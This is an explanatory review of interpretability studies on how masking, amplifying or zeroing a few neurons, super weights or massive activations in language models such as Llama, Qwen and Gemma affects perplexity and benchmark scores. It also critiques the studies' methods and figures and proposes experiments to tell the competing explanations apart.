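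An exploratory, unreviewed experiment on Gemma-2-2B gives some idea of what such a curve can look like. A researcher changed the activation of one hidden unit in layer 18 while the model completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and measured the score of "Austin" minus the score of "the". Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the activation increased this difference slightly, by roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Setting the activation to zero reduced it, and so did large changes in either direction. If the effect were proportional to the change in activation, increases and decreases would have moved the difference in opposite directions. The test covered one prompt and one hidden unit, which the researcher had picked for its unusual activations.

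The same researcher also moved groups of hidden units towards the activations they had in a sentence about San Francisco, which made "Sacramento" more likely. The effect grew steadily until the units reached those activations, then levelled off or declined as they were pushed further. In one run, the score of "Sacramento" gained 5.71 on that of "Austin", less than the 7.70 predicted by a linear estimate. These results fit a response that is roughly proportional for moderate steps and flattens for larger ones. They don't support the idea that the effect of amplification generally grows faster than the step, although the largest steps were far smaller than those that amplifying by a factor of 20 would produce in many neurons.

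### Many connected features moved at once

The remaining explanation is the only one that depends on the number of features. A neuron takes part in many features, but only a few are active on any given token. Masking the neuron can weaken only the active ones, whereas amplifying it can switch on inactive features.

Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1. The first is a super-neuron with an entry of 0.2 in each of 500 feature directions. If one of those features is active with a strength of 5 and accounts for the neuron's whole activation, masking the neuron lowers the feature's strength from 5 to 4.8, a loss of 4 per cent, because other neurons carry the rest. The second neuron has an entry of 0.9 in a single feature, which is active with a strength of about 1.1. Masking it lowers that feature's strength to about 0.2, a loss of 81 per cent.

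Amplifying both neurons by a factor of 20 raises each activation by 19. The second neuron's only feature gains 17, while the super-neuron adds 3.8 to each of its 500 features, including hundreds that had been inactive. If the later layers respond only to strong features, masking the super-neuron will have little effect and amplifying it will have a large one. Masking the second neuron will have a larger effect than masking the super-neuron. This would produce both patterns that Gong and colleagues found.

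The argument depends on several untested assumptions. It assumes that less polysemantic neurons have larger entries in their features than super-neurons do, but Gong and colleagues do not compare connection strength across the two groups. It also assumes that later layers respond to roughly the same directions that the sparse autoencoder found. If five hundred features all become stronger, they will favour different tokens, so their effects on the output may partly cancel. Whether the reported measure would then rise depends on how many of those features count as targets.

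### Experiments that would decide between them

The simplest test is to compare masking a neuron with doubling its activation a, since these change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions (−a and +a). Doubling lies within the range of factors that Gong and colleagues used, so their existing runs could show whether it affects a super-neuron about as much as masking does. If it does, most of the gap between masking and amplification comes from step size.

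A full dose-response curve would extend this comparison to larger changes in activation. A factor of 20 would be compared with −18, since the two change the activation by +19a and −19a. In the normalisation example, a factor of −18 leaves the remainder with a share of 0.486, close to the 0.447 at a factor of 20. Normalisation would be a likely cause if both factors damaged unrelated predictions equally, while a strong effect from the positive factor alone would suggest that the neuron's own features were responsible. The researchers would have to report changes in the tokens' scores as well as relative changes in probability, because the softmax can distort the shape of a curve based on probabilities alone.

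The third test would check the ranking by comparing each super-neuron with randomly chosen neurons from the same layer and the same type of vector, with equally large activations and outputs. For a coordinate of the residual stream, matching the activation alone is enough only if the learned multipliers in the next normalisation are also similar. For a hidden unit, the size of the output is the activation times the length of the unit's column in the down-projection. If the matched neurons behaved like super-neurons, the number of features would not matter.

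The table sets out what each explanation predicts. The predictions follow from the arguments above and are not published results.

| Explanation | Doubling compared with masking | Factor −18 compared with factor 20 | Random neurons of equal activation and output size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Equal and opposite | Equal and opposite | Same effects as super-neurons |
| Normalisation | Almost equal and opposite | Similar damage to unrelated predictions | Same effects |
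| Low resting activation | Both close to zero | Both small in most cases | Same effects |
| Compensation | Later layers reduce both effects | Later layers reduce neither effect much | Different only if later layers repair super-neurons better |
| Values outside the training range | Both small on a plateau | Both potentially large, not necessarily opposite | Different only if the plateaus differ |
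| Many connected features | Both small | Both large, towards different features | Weaker response to amplification, stronger response to masking |

Two further controls would separate explanations that make similar predictions. Researchers could hold the normalisation factors at their original values during the intervention, as Rushing and Nanda recommend for ablation. Any effect that disappears must have come from the rescaling. They could also hold the outputs of all later layers fixed, leaving only the neuron's direct effect. If masking a super-neuron then did much more damage than before, later layers must have been compensating for its loss.

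## Which neurons make a model collapse when they are masked?

Qin and colleagues found a set of 3 to 45 "critical neurons" in each of 21 open models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Masking the whole set raises a model's perplexity at least tenfold. Most of these neurons are in the down-projections of the first and last few layers.

Two other groups have caused similar collapses. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, masked what they call keystone neurons in 19 language models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, masked neurons in two models that take images as well as text. The neurons Lu and colleagues found in one of their models resemble critical neurons, but most keystone neurons seem to be different.

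### Ranking neurons by their response to noise

The search for critical neurons has two stages and needs only one short text. In the first stage, Qin and colleagues run the model on the text and then on 100 copies with random noise added to the token embeddings. The importance of a neuron s is the average change in its activation:

Imp(s) = (1/K) · Σ |Aₛ(x) − Aₛ(x + α·εₖ)|

Here x is the embedded text, Aₛ is the neuron's activation, εₖ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, K is the number of noisy copies (100) and α is the strength of the noise (5). The score favours neurons with large activations. A neuron with an activation of 40 on the clean text and about 2 on the noisy copies scores about 38, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.3 scores only 0.2, even though its activation dropped by 40%.

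In the second stage, the researchers mask the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and stop once perplexity on the text has risen tenfold. This keeps the search short, but the resulting set may not be the smallest possible. If masking only the first and fourth neurons were enough, the method would still return all of the top four.

The search result hardly depends on the text. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the search returned seven neurons for every text of ten tokens or more, and between 10 and 39 for shorter ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it returned three neurons for each of 16 texts in five languages. The researchers treat this consistency as evidence that critical neurons are a property of the model rather than the input. The strength of the noise may also contribute. The entries of a token embedding in Llama models are usually far smaller than 1, so noise with a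 standard deviation of 5 overwhelms the text and makes the noisy runs similar for all texts.

### How far perplexity rises

The damage varies enormously between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Critical neurons | WikiText-103 perplexity before | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
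| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Masking five or fewer neurons is enough to make 12 of the 21 models collapse, and the number required does not consistently increase with model size. The perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, not in a 72-billion-parameter model as the paper's abstract states. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200, or a little over three orders of magnitude.

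The masked models failed in different ways. Gemma-7B was confidently wrong, as its perplexity means that the correct token typically received a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, far less than an even guess over its 256,000 tokens would give it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did somewhat better than an even guess over its vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct remained far better than chance even with 45 neurons masked, and its perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, rose less than tenfold, from 10.98 to 94.

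The threshold matters most for models like this last one. When the researchers changed it from a tenfold rise to a hundredfold one, masking 1,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was not enough to reach it. In Gemma-7B, masking the same three neurons was enough even for a rise of 20 orders of magnitude. The term "critical" therefore covers both neurons whose masking makes a model lose language completely and neurons whose masking makes it much worse at language.

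The larger collapses are obvious in the output. When prompted for the capital of France, masked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct printed a row of backslashes, and masked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct printed a mixture of symbols, digits and stray characters. After masking, these two models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks.

Several of those scores measure the form of an answer, not whether it is correct. For HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Qin and colleagues counted how often they could extract code from the output, but did not run the code. For MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, a response passed if it contained at least two of six signs of reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol or a word like "therefore". For SimpleQA, which asks factual questions, a response passed if it shared one word with the correct answer. Other settings made the tests unusually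 hard. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained to reason at length, could write only 512 tokens per problem on MATH and scored 14.2 per cent before any masking.

The zeros are believable, since a row of backslashes fails all seven tests. But they all have the same cause, which is that the model cannot write text, so they are not separate findings about knowledge, coding and reasoning.

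### Three neurons out of how many?

Qin and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has more than 1.1 billion neurons, but its 80 layers of 29,568 hidden units each add up to only 2.4 million. The paper does not explain the difference, but its figures can be used to work out where it comes from.

For each model, the researchers report the critical neurons as a share of all neurons. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five neurons make up 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of the total, which implies a total of about 226 million. That is 115 times the number of values that the model's attention and feed-forward parts compute for one token, which is 61,440 per layer, or 1.97 million over 32 layers. This count includes the outputs of the four attention matrices, the gate-, up- and down-projections, the nonlinear function, and the feed-forward block as a whole.

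The same multiplier fits Llama and Qwen models of several sizes. For both Gemma models, which split text into tokens differently, it is about 111. The multiplier is therefore most likely the number of tokens in the input text, because the total counts each value once per token. The paper reports a text length of 30 tokens, which does not fit, so the text that produced these totals was probably longer. The sum also counts the down-projection's output twice, because it is also the output of the feed-forward block.

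Without the token positions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has about 9.9 million neurons by this count. Its down-projections have 655,360 output coordinates. Three of those would be about one in 218,000, which is tiny but still much larger than three in a billion. Qin and colleagues' conference slides describe the same rate as a share of "total parameters", which cannot be right either, because three out of 72 billion is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

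The reconstruction supports the earlier reading that a down-projection neuron in this study is a coordinate of the block's output, not a hidden unit. It leaves open whether masking a neuron affects every token. The formulas identify a neuron only by its layer and index, so masking it should set that coordinate to zero at every token. But if the list of neurons also distinguished token positions, masking one could change a coordinate at only a single token, a much smaller intervention.

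### Masking some of the neurons but not all

Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. The table gives the lowest and highest perplexity for each number of masked neurons.

| Neurons masked | Combinations | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 4 | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
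| Two | 6 | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Three | 4 | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1 | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

In the 1B model, masking the four neurons one at a time raises perplexity by 3.1, 2.2, 2.8 and 1.1 per cent. If the neurons acted independently, these effects would multiply, and masking all four together would raise perplexity by about 9.5 per cent, to 19.6. The actual perplexity with all four masked is about 80,000 times that.

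The results fit redundancy better than the researchers' conclusion that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. In the 1B model, leaving any one of the four neurons unmasked was enough to keep perplexity at 24.9 or below, and the model collapsed only when all four were masked. If each neuron needed the other three, masking any one of them should have broken the circuit. The test also confirms that, in each of these two sets, every neuron must be masked to cause the collapse. There is no such confirmation for the other 19 models, including the one with 45 critical neurons.

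Qin and colleagues call the sudden rise a phase transition. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the probability of "Paris" in answer to the question about France was 0.74 after masking one critical neuron, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after all three. Masking the third neuron caused by far the largest drop, but the probability had already been falling before that.

### Weakening, reversing and amplifying critical neurons

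The researchers also scaled all the critical neurons of two large models by a factor β and measured perplexity on 1,000 samples from WikiText-103.

| β | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

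These models seem to depend mainly on the activations staying large, and less on their sign. Reversing the sign of an activation a changes it by −2a, twice as much as masking, yet in the Llama model it leaves perplexity about 150,000 times lower than masking does. The size of the change therefore cannot explain these results. Halving the activations does almost no harm, while cutting them to 30 per cent raises perplexity to 2,194.

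Normalisation could produce this pattern, because it divides the vector by its overall size, which stays the same when an entry's sign is reversed. Suppose the critical coordinates have a combined length of 20 and the rest of the vector has a length of 1. After normalisation, the rest has a length of 0.05 when β is 1 or −1, 0.10 when β is 0.5, and 0.16 when β is 0.3. When β is 0, its length is 1, twenty times the usual size, so every later computation receives input on a scale that did not occur in training.

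The same mechanism could explain the redundancy in the small models. If four neurons in the same vector are equally active, keeping only one of them halves their combined length, as multiplying all four by 0.5 would. Qin and colleagues tested these two kinds of change on different models, and neither destroyed a model it was tested on. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and it assumes that the critical coordinates are much larger than the rest.

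The effect of amplifying critical neurons varies by model. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, masking them raises perplexity to 21,948, while amplifying them by a factor of 5 raises it only to 12.5. Super-neurons showed the opposite pattern, with little effect when masked and a large effect when amplified. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, however, both masking and amplifying critical neurons do great damage.

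The two experiments are also hard to compare, because Gong and colleagues changed one neuron at a time and measured the shift in the output, whereas Qin and colleagues changed a whole set and measured the damage. Masking the critical neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct one at a time would also have looked nearly harmless. A neuron could in principle be both a super-neuron and a critical neuron. But nobody has counted the sparse-autoencoder features of critical neurons, and the 21 models that Qin and colleagues searched did not include GPT-2 Small or Pythia-70M, the models with known super-neurons.

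### What the controls rule out

In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by size of activation, or by size of gradient (how strongly perplexity responds to a tiny change in the neuron). None of these choices did nearly as much damage as masking the three to seven critical neurons. This shows that a collapse requires masking particular neurons, which are hard to find by chance.

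The control experiments on other parts of the model gave less clear-cut results. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the up- and gate-projections raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers call this mild, but both rises exceed their own tenfold threshold and are larger than the rise they counted as a collapse in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Masking far fewer neurons in the down-projection is enough to cause a collapse, but masking the up- and gate-projections can also do serious harm. There is stronger evidence that masking attention neurons does not cause a collapse. Masking the top 1,000 raised perplexity about sixfold in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and by less than half in the two Llama models.

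Masking randomly chosen neurons sometimes damaged the model too. Across 100 draws of 1,000 neurons from the up-projections of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity averaged 113 with a standard deviation of 191, so some draws must have done far more damage than others. The random control for the gate-projection is unusable because its published figures are identical to those for the highest-ranked neurons and have no standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

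Qin and colleagues also ran three models at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision and found almost the same masked perplexities each time, which rules out rounding errors as the cause. They also conclude from this that critical neurons are not "scale outliers", meaning neurons that merely have unusually large activations. That does not follow, because a neuron with an activation a thousand times larger than its neighbours' would behave the same way at all three precisions.

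Their checks on normalisation leave the same gap. They report that masking changed the "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every layer. But masking a coordinate that feeds into the residual stream must change the size of that stream at least slightly. The exact zero suggests they recorded something masking can't affect, such as the learned multipliers. In another test, they removed the normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time, and perplexity with the critical neurons masked stayed between 67,000 and 3.8 million. They don't report how the model performed without that normalisation when those neurons were intact, so removing the normalisation may have caused part of the damage.

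### Do critical neurons survive further training?

Qin and colleagues took the critical neurons of two models and masked the same positions in related models.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B | 7 | 4.35 | 33.3 million |
| Meta-Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 4.25 | 21.4 million |
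| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3.85 million |

The unmasked perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is 6.48 here but 10.23 in the paper's main results on the same dataset. The researchers do not explain the difference, which is small compared with the effect of masking.

The base models depend on the same neurons as the versions trained to follow instructions, so the dependence probably arises before instruction training. A new search in each variant might still return a different set. DeepSeek made its 70B distilled model by further training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the search found three critical neurons in it instead of seven. Later training can evidently change how many neurons must be masked to make the model collapse, even if the important ones stay where they were.

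### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that are highly active whatever the task. They gave the model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and one mathematics problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged every neuron's absolute activation over the generated tokens. Within each matrix of each layer, they kept only the neurons that were among the most active for all four prompts. They then masked a growing share of these ranked neurons until the model's benchmark scores collapsed.

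This study includes neurons from the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward blocks. It counts 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or 38,912 per layer, which matches the model's dimensions only if each down-projection contributes its 14,336 inputs instead of its 4,096 outputs. A down-projection neuron in this study is therefore a hidden unit, whereas for Qin and colleagues it is an output coordinate.

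The sets of keystone neurons range from 22 in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and always make up less than 0.25 per cent of the model's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking 90 keystone neurons reduced accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 71.3 per cent to zero and raised perplexity on C4 from 11.8 to 522. Masking 90 random neurons left MMLU accuracy at 70.6 per cent. The researchers had to mask 144,064 random neurons to bring all four benchmark scores to zero.

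Searches with five separate groups of prompts found largely the same neurons. For any two groups, the neurons found with both made up, on average, between 74 and 97 per cent of those found with either, depending on the model. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions also shared many keystone neurons in most families, but not in Gemma 3.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25 per cent. A model that scores zero has stopped giving answers that the scoring program can recognise, and its knowledge may or may not be intact. In Qwen3-8B, all four benchmark scores fell to zero while perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. When perplexity is measured, the model is given the correct preceding text at every step, but on a benchmark it has to continue from its own words, so small errors can build up.

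By Qin and colleagues' standard, Qwen3-8B did not collapse at all, and neither did four of the other 18 models on C4. The two measures also give different results in the other direction. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, masking random neurons raised perplexity on C4 from 69 to 501, nearly as much as masking keystone neurons, which raised it to 521. But masking the random neurons lowered the model's MMLU score only from 47.7 to 45.8 per cent.

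Ji and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the collapse. Masking neurons with unusually large weights lowered the scores, but not to zero. Replacing each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix completely destroyed performance, so the collapse does not depend on setting neurons to zero. Holding keystone activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct constant, at either their average over a response or their value at the first generated token, also reduced all four scores to zero.

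This last result is surprising because the same researchers report that keystone neurons have large activations that vary little, and replacing a nearly constant value with its average should change almost nothing. The activations may be steady in size but not in sign, or small variations may matter a great deal when the activation is large. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

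When the researchers scaled all keystone neurons together in two Qwen2.5 models, benchmark scores soon fell whether they weakened or amplified the neurons. They could scale random neurons over a much wider range before scores fell. They also fine-tuned models by updating only the weights of keystone neurons, which gave better results in mathematics than updating every weight.

### Models that also process images

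Lu and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. Both pass an image through a vision encoder and a connecting module to a language model, which then writes the answer. The researchers ranked neurons with a score that combines activation and gradient:

I = average of |gradient|^α · |activation|

The gradient is taken of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and α sets how much the gradient counts. (This α is unrelated to the noise strength in Qin and colleagues' method.) The researchers ranked the neurons using 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups, and the prompt "Describe the object in this image". They tested the effect of masking on another 100 images per category.

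Besides perplexity, they used the CLIP score, a separate model's measure of how well a text matches an image. They counted a collapse when one more masking step raised perplexity at least tenfold and the CLIP score was 22 or lower, roughly the score of a randomly paired text and image.

LLaVA collapsed when four output coordinates of its down-projections were masked. Two are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of the model's 32 layers, counting from zero. Masking the same four caused a collapse in all ten categories. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 14,400. Masking five gate-projection neurons in the same two layers also caused a collapse. The model failed on text alone as well as with images, so a loss of vision does not explain the failure.

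Making InstructBLIP collapse required masking between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection neurons, depending on the category. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than LLaVA, but they also ranked the two models' neurons differently. They set α to 0 for LLaVA, which ranks neurons by activation alone, and to 1 for InstructBLIP, which includes the gradient. Both systems use versions of Vicuna-7B with the same number and width of layers, so InstructBLIP may have a similarly small set of critical neurons that the ranking with gradients places far down the list. Ranking its neurons by activation alone would test this.

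Masking enough neurons in the vision components left the models still able to write sentences, but the sentences no longer matched the picture. Perplexity rose no more than about fivefold in all these cases. In LLaVA, the CLIP score fell below 22 only after masking 61 to 97 per cent of the connecting module or 17 to 30 per cent of the vision encoder. InstructBLIP's connecting module was much more sensitive, and masking 30 to 150 of its 9,216 neurons was enough.

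Judged by the CLIP score, the language model also collapsed less suddenly than perplexity suggests. As the researchers masked LLaVA's first four gate-projection neurons, the score for pictures of cars fell from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed almost level, and perplexity jumped only when they masked the fifth.

### Did the three studies find the same neurons?

The four output coordinates in LLaVA look like critical neurons. They are the same kind of unit and are in the first and last few layers, and masking a handful of them is enough to destroy the model's language ability. But Lu and colleagues found them by activation alone, a method that failed in the 70-billion-parameter models Qin and colleagues tested. Whether the method works may depend on the model or on details such as which token's activation is used.

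Keystone neurons occur throughout the attention and feed-forward matrices, and in the Llama and Gemma models they are spread fairly evenly over the layers. Six models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison of the damage from masking on C4.

| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity without them | Keystone neurons | Perplexity without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 1.08 million | 69 | 52.5 |
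| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 1.41 million | 42 | 779 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 1,190 | 563 | 521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 76,100 | 1,077 | 18,824 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 3,700 | 2,090 | 7,068 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 255,000 | 126 | 20,981 |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, masking three critical neurons raised perplexity to about a million, while masking 69 keystone neurons raised it only to 52.5. If those 69 had included the hidden units on which the critical coordinates depend, perplexity should have risen far more. The two methods very probably found different things, at least in this model. In the 7B and 8B models, where both interventions raise perplexity into the thousands or higher, the two sets could overlap.

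The responses to scaling support the same conclusion. Halving the activations of critical neurons does little harm, while Ji and colleagues report steep losses from comparatively modest changes to keystone neurons. This comparison is weaker because the two groups studied different models, and one measured perplexity while the other measured benchmark accuracy.

None of the three groups compared its neurons with another group's. One could test the connection directly by tracing which hidden units in one model, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, supply most of the activation of its four critical coordinates. If those units are on the keystone list, masking them alone should raise perplexity as much as masking the four coordinates.

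## Does the collapse come from single weights and very large activations?

For most critical neurons, the collapse probably does come from single weights and very large activations. In several models, a single weight in an early down-projection produces an enormous activation at one coordinate, and setting that weight to zero leaves the model unable to write coherent text. Critical neurons tend to be in the layers that create or remove such activations. The link is an inference, since no direct comparison of the coordinates was known as of October 2026. Super-neurons behave differently and are probably something else.

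### From one weight to an attention sink

Several studies together suggest a chain of five steps. This example uses invented numbers for the first token of a text, in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, most with a magnitude of about 0.5.

1. In an early feed-forward block, one hidden unit reaches an activation of 400. Its weight to output coordinate j is 2, so it adds 800 to that coordinate. All the other hidden units together add about 1.
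2. The block adds its output to the residual stream, which now has a massive activation of about 800 at coordinate j.
3. Later blocks add little to this coordinate, so it stays near 800 through most of the model.
4. Each later block normalises its input. In the normalised copy, coordinate j is about 64 and the others are about 0.04, whereas without the massive activation they would be about 1. The copy is therefore almost the same for every text.
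5. Each attention head computes the token's key from this copy, so the key is almost constant too, and training can shape the queries of later tokens to match it. If the first token scores 2 and each of 99 other tokens scores −4, the softmax gives the first token 80 per cent of the attention. It has become an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content.

A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. The first token's value vector is nearly constant, so attending to it adds about the same vector in every text.

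With the large weight set to zero, coordinate j receives about 1 instead of 800, and the other coordinates enter the later layers at 25 times their usual size. The token's key now depends on its content. If the token's score drops to −4, it receives 1 per cent of the attention and the other 99 tokens share the rest, so the head adds information from them that it would otherwise have left out.

### Finding the super weight and removing it

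Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one weight can ruin a model with billions of parameters. Their search for such weights needs only one prompt. One hidden unit dominates an output coordinate of the down-projection if both its activation and its weight are unusually large. They therefore plot the largest input and the largest output of every down-projection. In Llama-7B, both plots spike in layer 2, counting from zero. The input spike is at hidden unit 7003 and the output spike is at coordinate 3968, so the weight connecting the two is the candidate. They set it to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

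| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.11 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14 | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero, activation restored | 50.09 | 721 | 476 |

Guessing would score about 29 per cent on these tests. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by a factor of 214, a little over two orders of magnitude rather than the three claimed in the paper's abstract. The model's predictions also shifted towards common function words and punctuation. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model's most likely next word was "cold", at 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

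Removing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75 per cent. To test whether this explained the damage, Yu and colleagues put the original activation back at the layer where it first appears. They calculated that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because two of the restored model's seven scores seem to have been copied by mistake from the unmodified model. Those two scores (56.93 on HellaSwag and 70.01 on Winogrande) match the unmodified model's to the second decimal, while the other five are far below it. Without those two tests, the recovery is 31 per cent. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, it is only about a tenth on each of the two perplexity datasets.

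Much of the damage must therefore come from something other than the loss of the massive activation. A weight acts at every token, so removing it also changes coordinate 3968 at tokens where the activation is not massive, and restoring one activation does not undo those changes. The example above also suggests that a 75 per cent cut at the first token alone should do little, since reducing its massive activation from 800 to 200 would still leave coordinate j at 63 after normalisation, with the others at 0.16. However, the example may be too simple, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed when Qin and colleagues cut its critical neurons to 30 per cent of their activation.

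Most of the models that Yu and colleagues searched have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Several super weights in a model often write to the same coordinate. All four in OLMo-7B write to coordinate 269, although they are in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24. In Phi-3-mini, two hidden units in different layers each have large weights to the same three coordinates. Deleting one weight can therefore have quite different effects from masking one coordinate.

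### Massive activations and earlier outliers

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had already described outlier dimensions in *BERT Busters*. These are a few coordinates with abnormally large weights. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of that work, the outliers begin to form early in training and cause spikes in the model's output vectors, and disabling them makes the model much worse. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) then described outlier features in large language models, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens.

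Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, distinguished outlier features from massive activations, which are far larger but occur at only a few tokens. By their loose definition, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. These four values occurred at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Using Dettmers and colleagues' definition, the researchers also found 10 outlier features in this model and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of them at a coordinate with massive activations.

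To find out what the massive activations do, they changed them in the layer where they first appear:

| Model | Intervention | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50 |
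| Llama 2 13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting the same number of average-sized activations to zero did no harm. A massive activation therefore matters a great deal but carries almost no information about the text, since a constant can replace it. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare it to a bias, a fixed number that a layer adds regardless of its input. The mean-value runs make it unlikely that these activations take part in understanding the text, although the zeroed runs alone might suggest that they do.

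The coordinates agree with those of the super weights.

| Model | Coordinates with massive activations | Coordinate that the super weight writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415 and 2533 | 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100 and 4743 | 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B | 2070 and 3398 (Mixtral) | 2070 (Mistral) |

The last row is only suggestive, because Mixtral and Mistral are different models from the same developer. In the two Llama models, the layers also match after adjusting for one group numbering them from one and the other from zero.

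### How a feed-forward block makes one coordinate so large

A large weight still needs a very active hidden unit to multiply. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out where that activity comes from in Llama 2 7B. At the tokens with massive activations, the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged. Each hidden unit's activation is then roughly the product of two weighted sums of the same normalised input h, and output coordinate k is

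yₖ ≈ Σ Dₖᵢ · (gᵢ · h) · (vᵢ · h)

Here gᵢ and vᵢ are the rows of the gate- and up-projections that belong to hidden unit i. At the coordinates with massive activations, some of the weights Dₖᵢ are exceptionally large, and for those units gᵢ and vᵢ point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying two nearly parallel projections of h amounts to squaring one of them, so the sum reduces to

yₖ ≈ λₖ · (s · h)²

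where λₖ is a large number and s is a direction of length one. Normalisation gives h a length of about 64 in a model of width 4,096, so (s · h)² is 4,096 times the squared cosine between s and h. A token with a cosine of 0.1 receives about 41λₖ, and one with a cosine of 0.9 receives about 3,318λₖ. Nine times the alignment produces 81 times the output, which is why only a few tokens have massive activations. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

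One or two early blocks create the massive activations, and one or a few late blocks remove them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between also add to these coordinates, but each typically adds a hundred to a thousand times less. In Llama 2 7B, the activations appear in the second of 32 blocks and disappear in the 31st.

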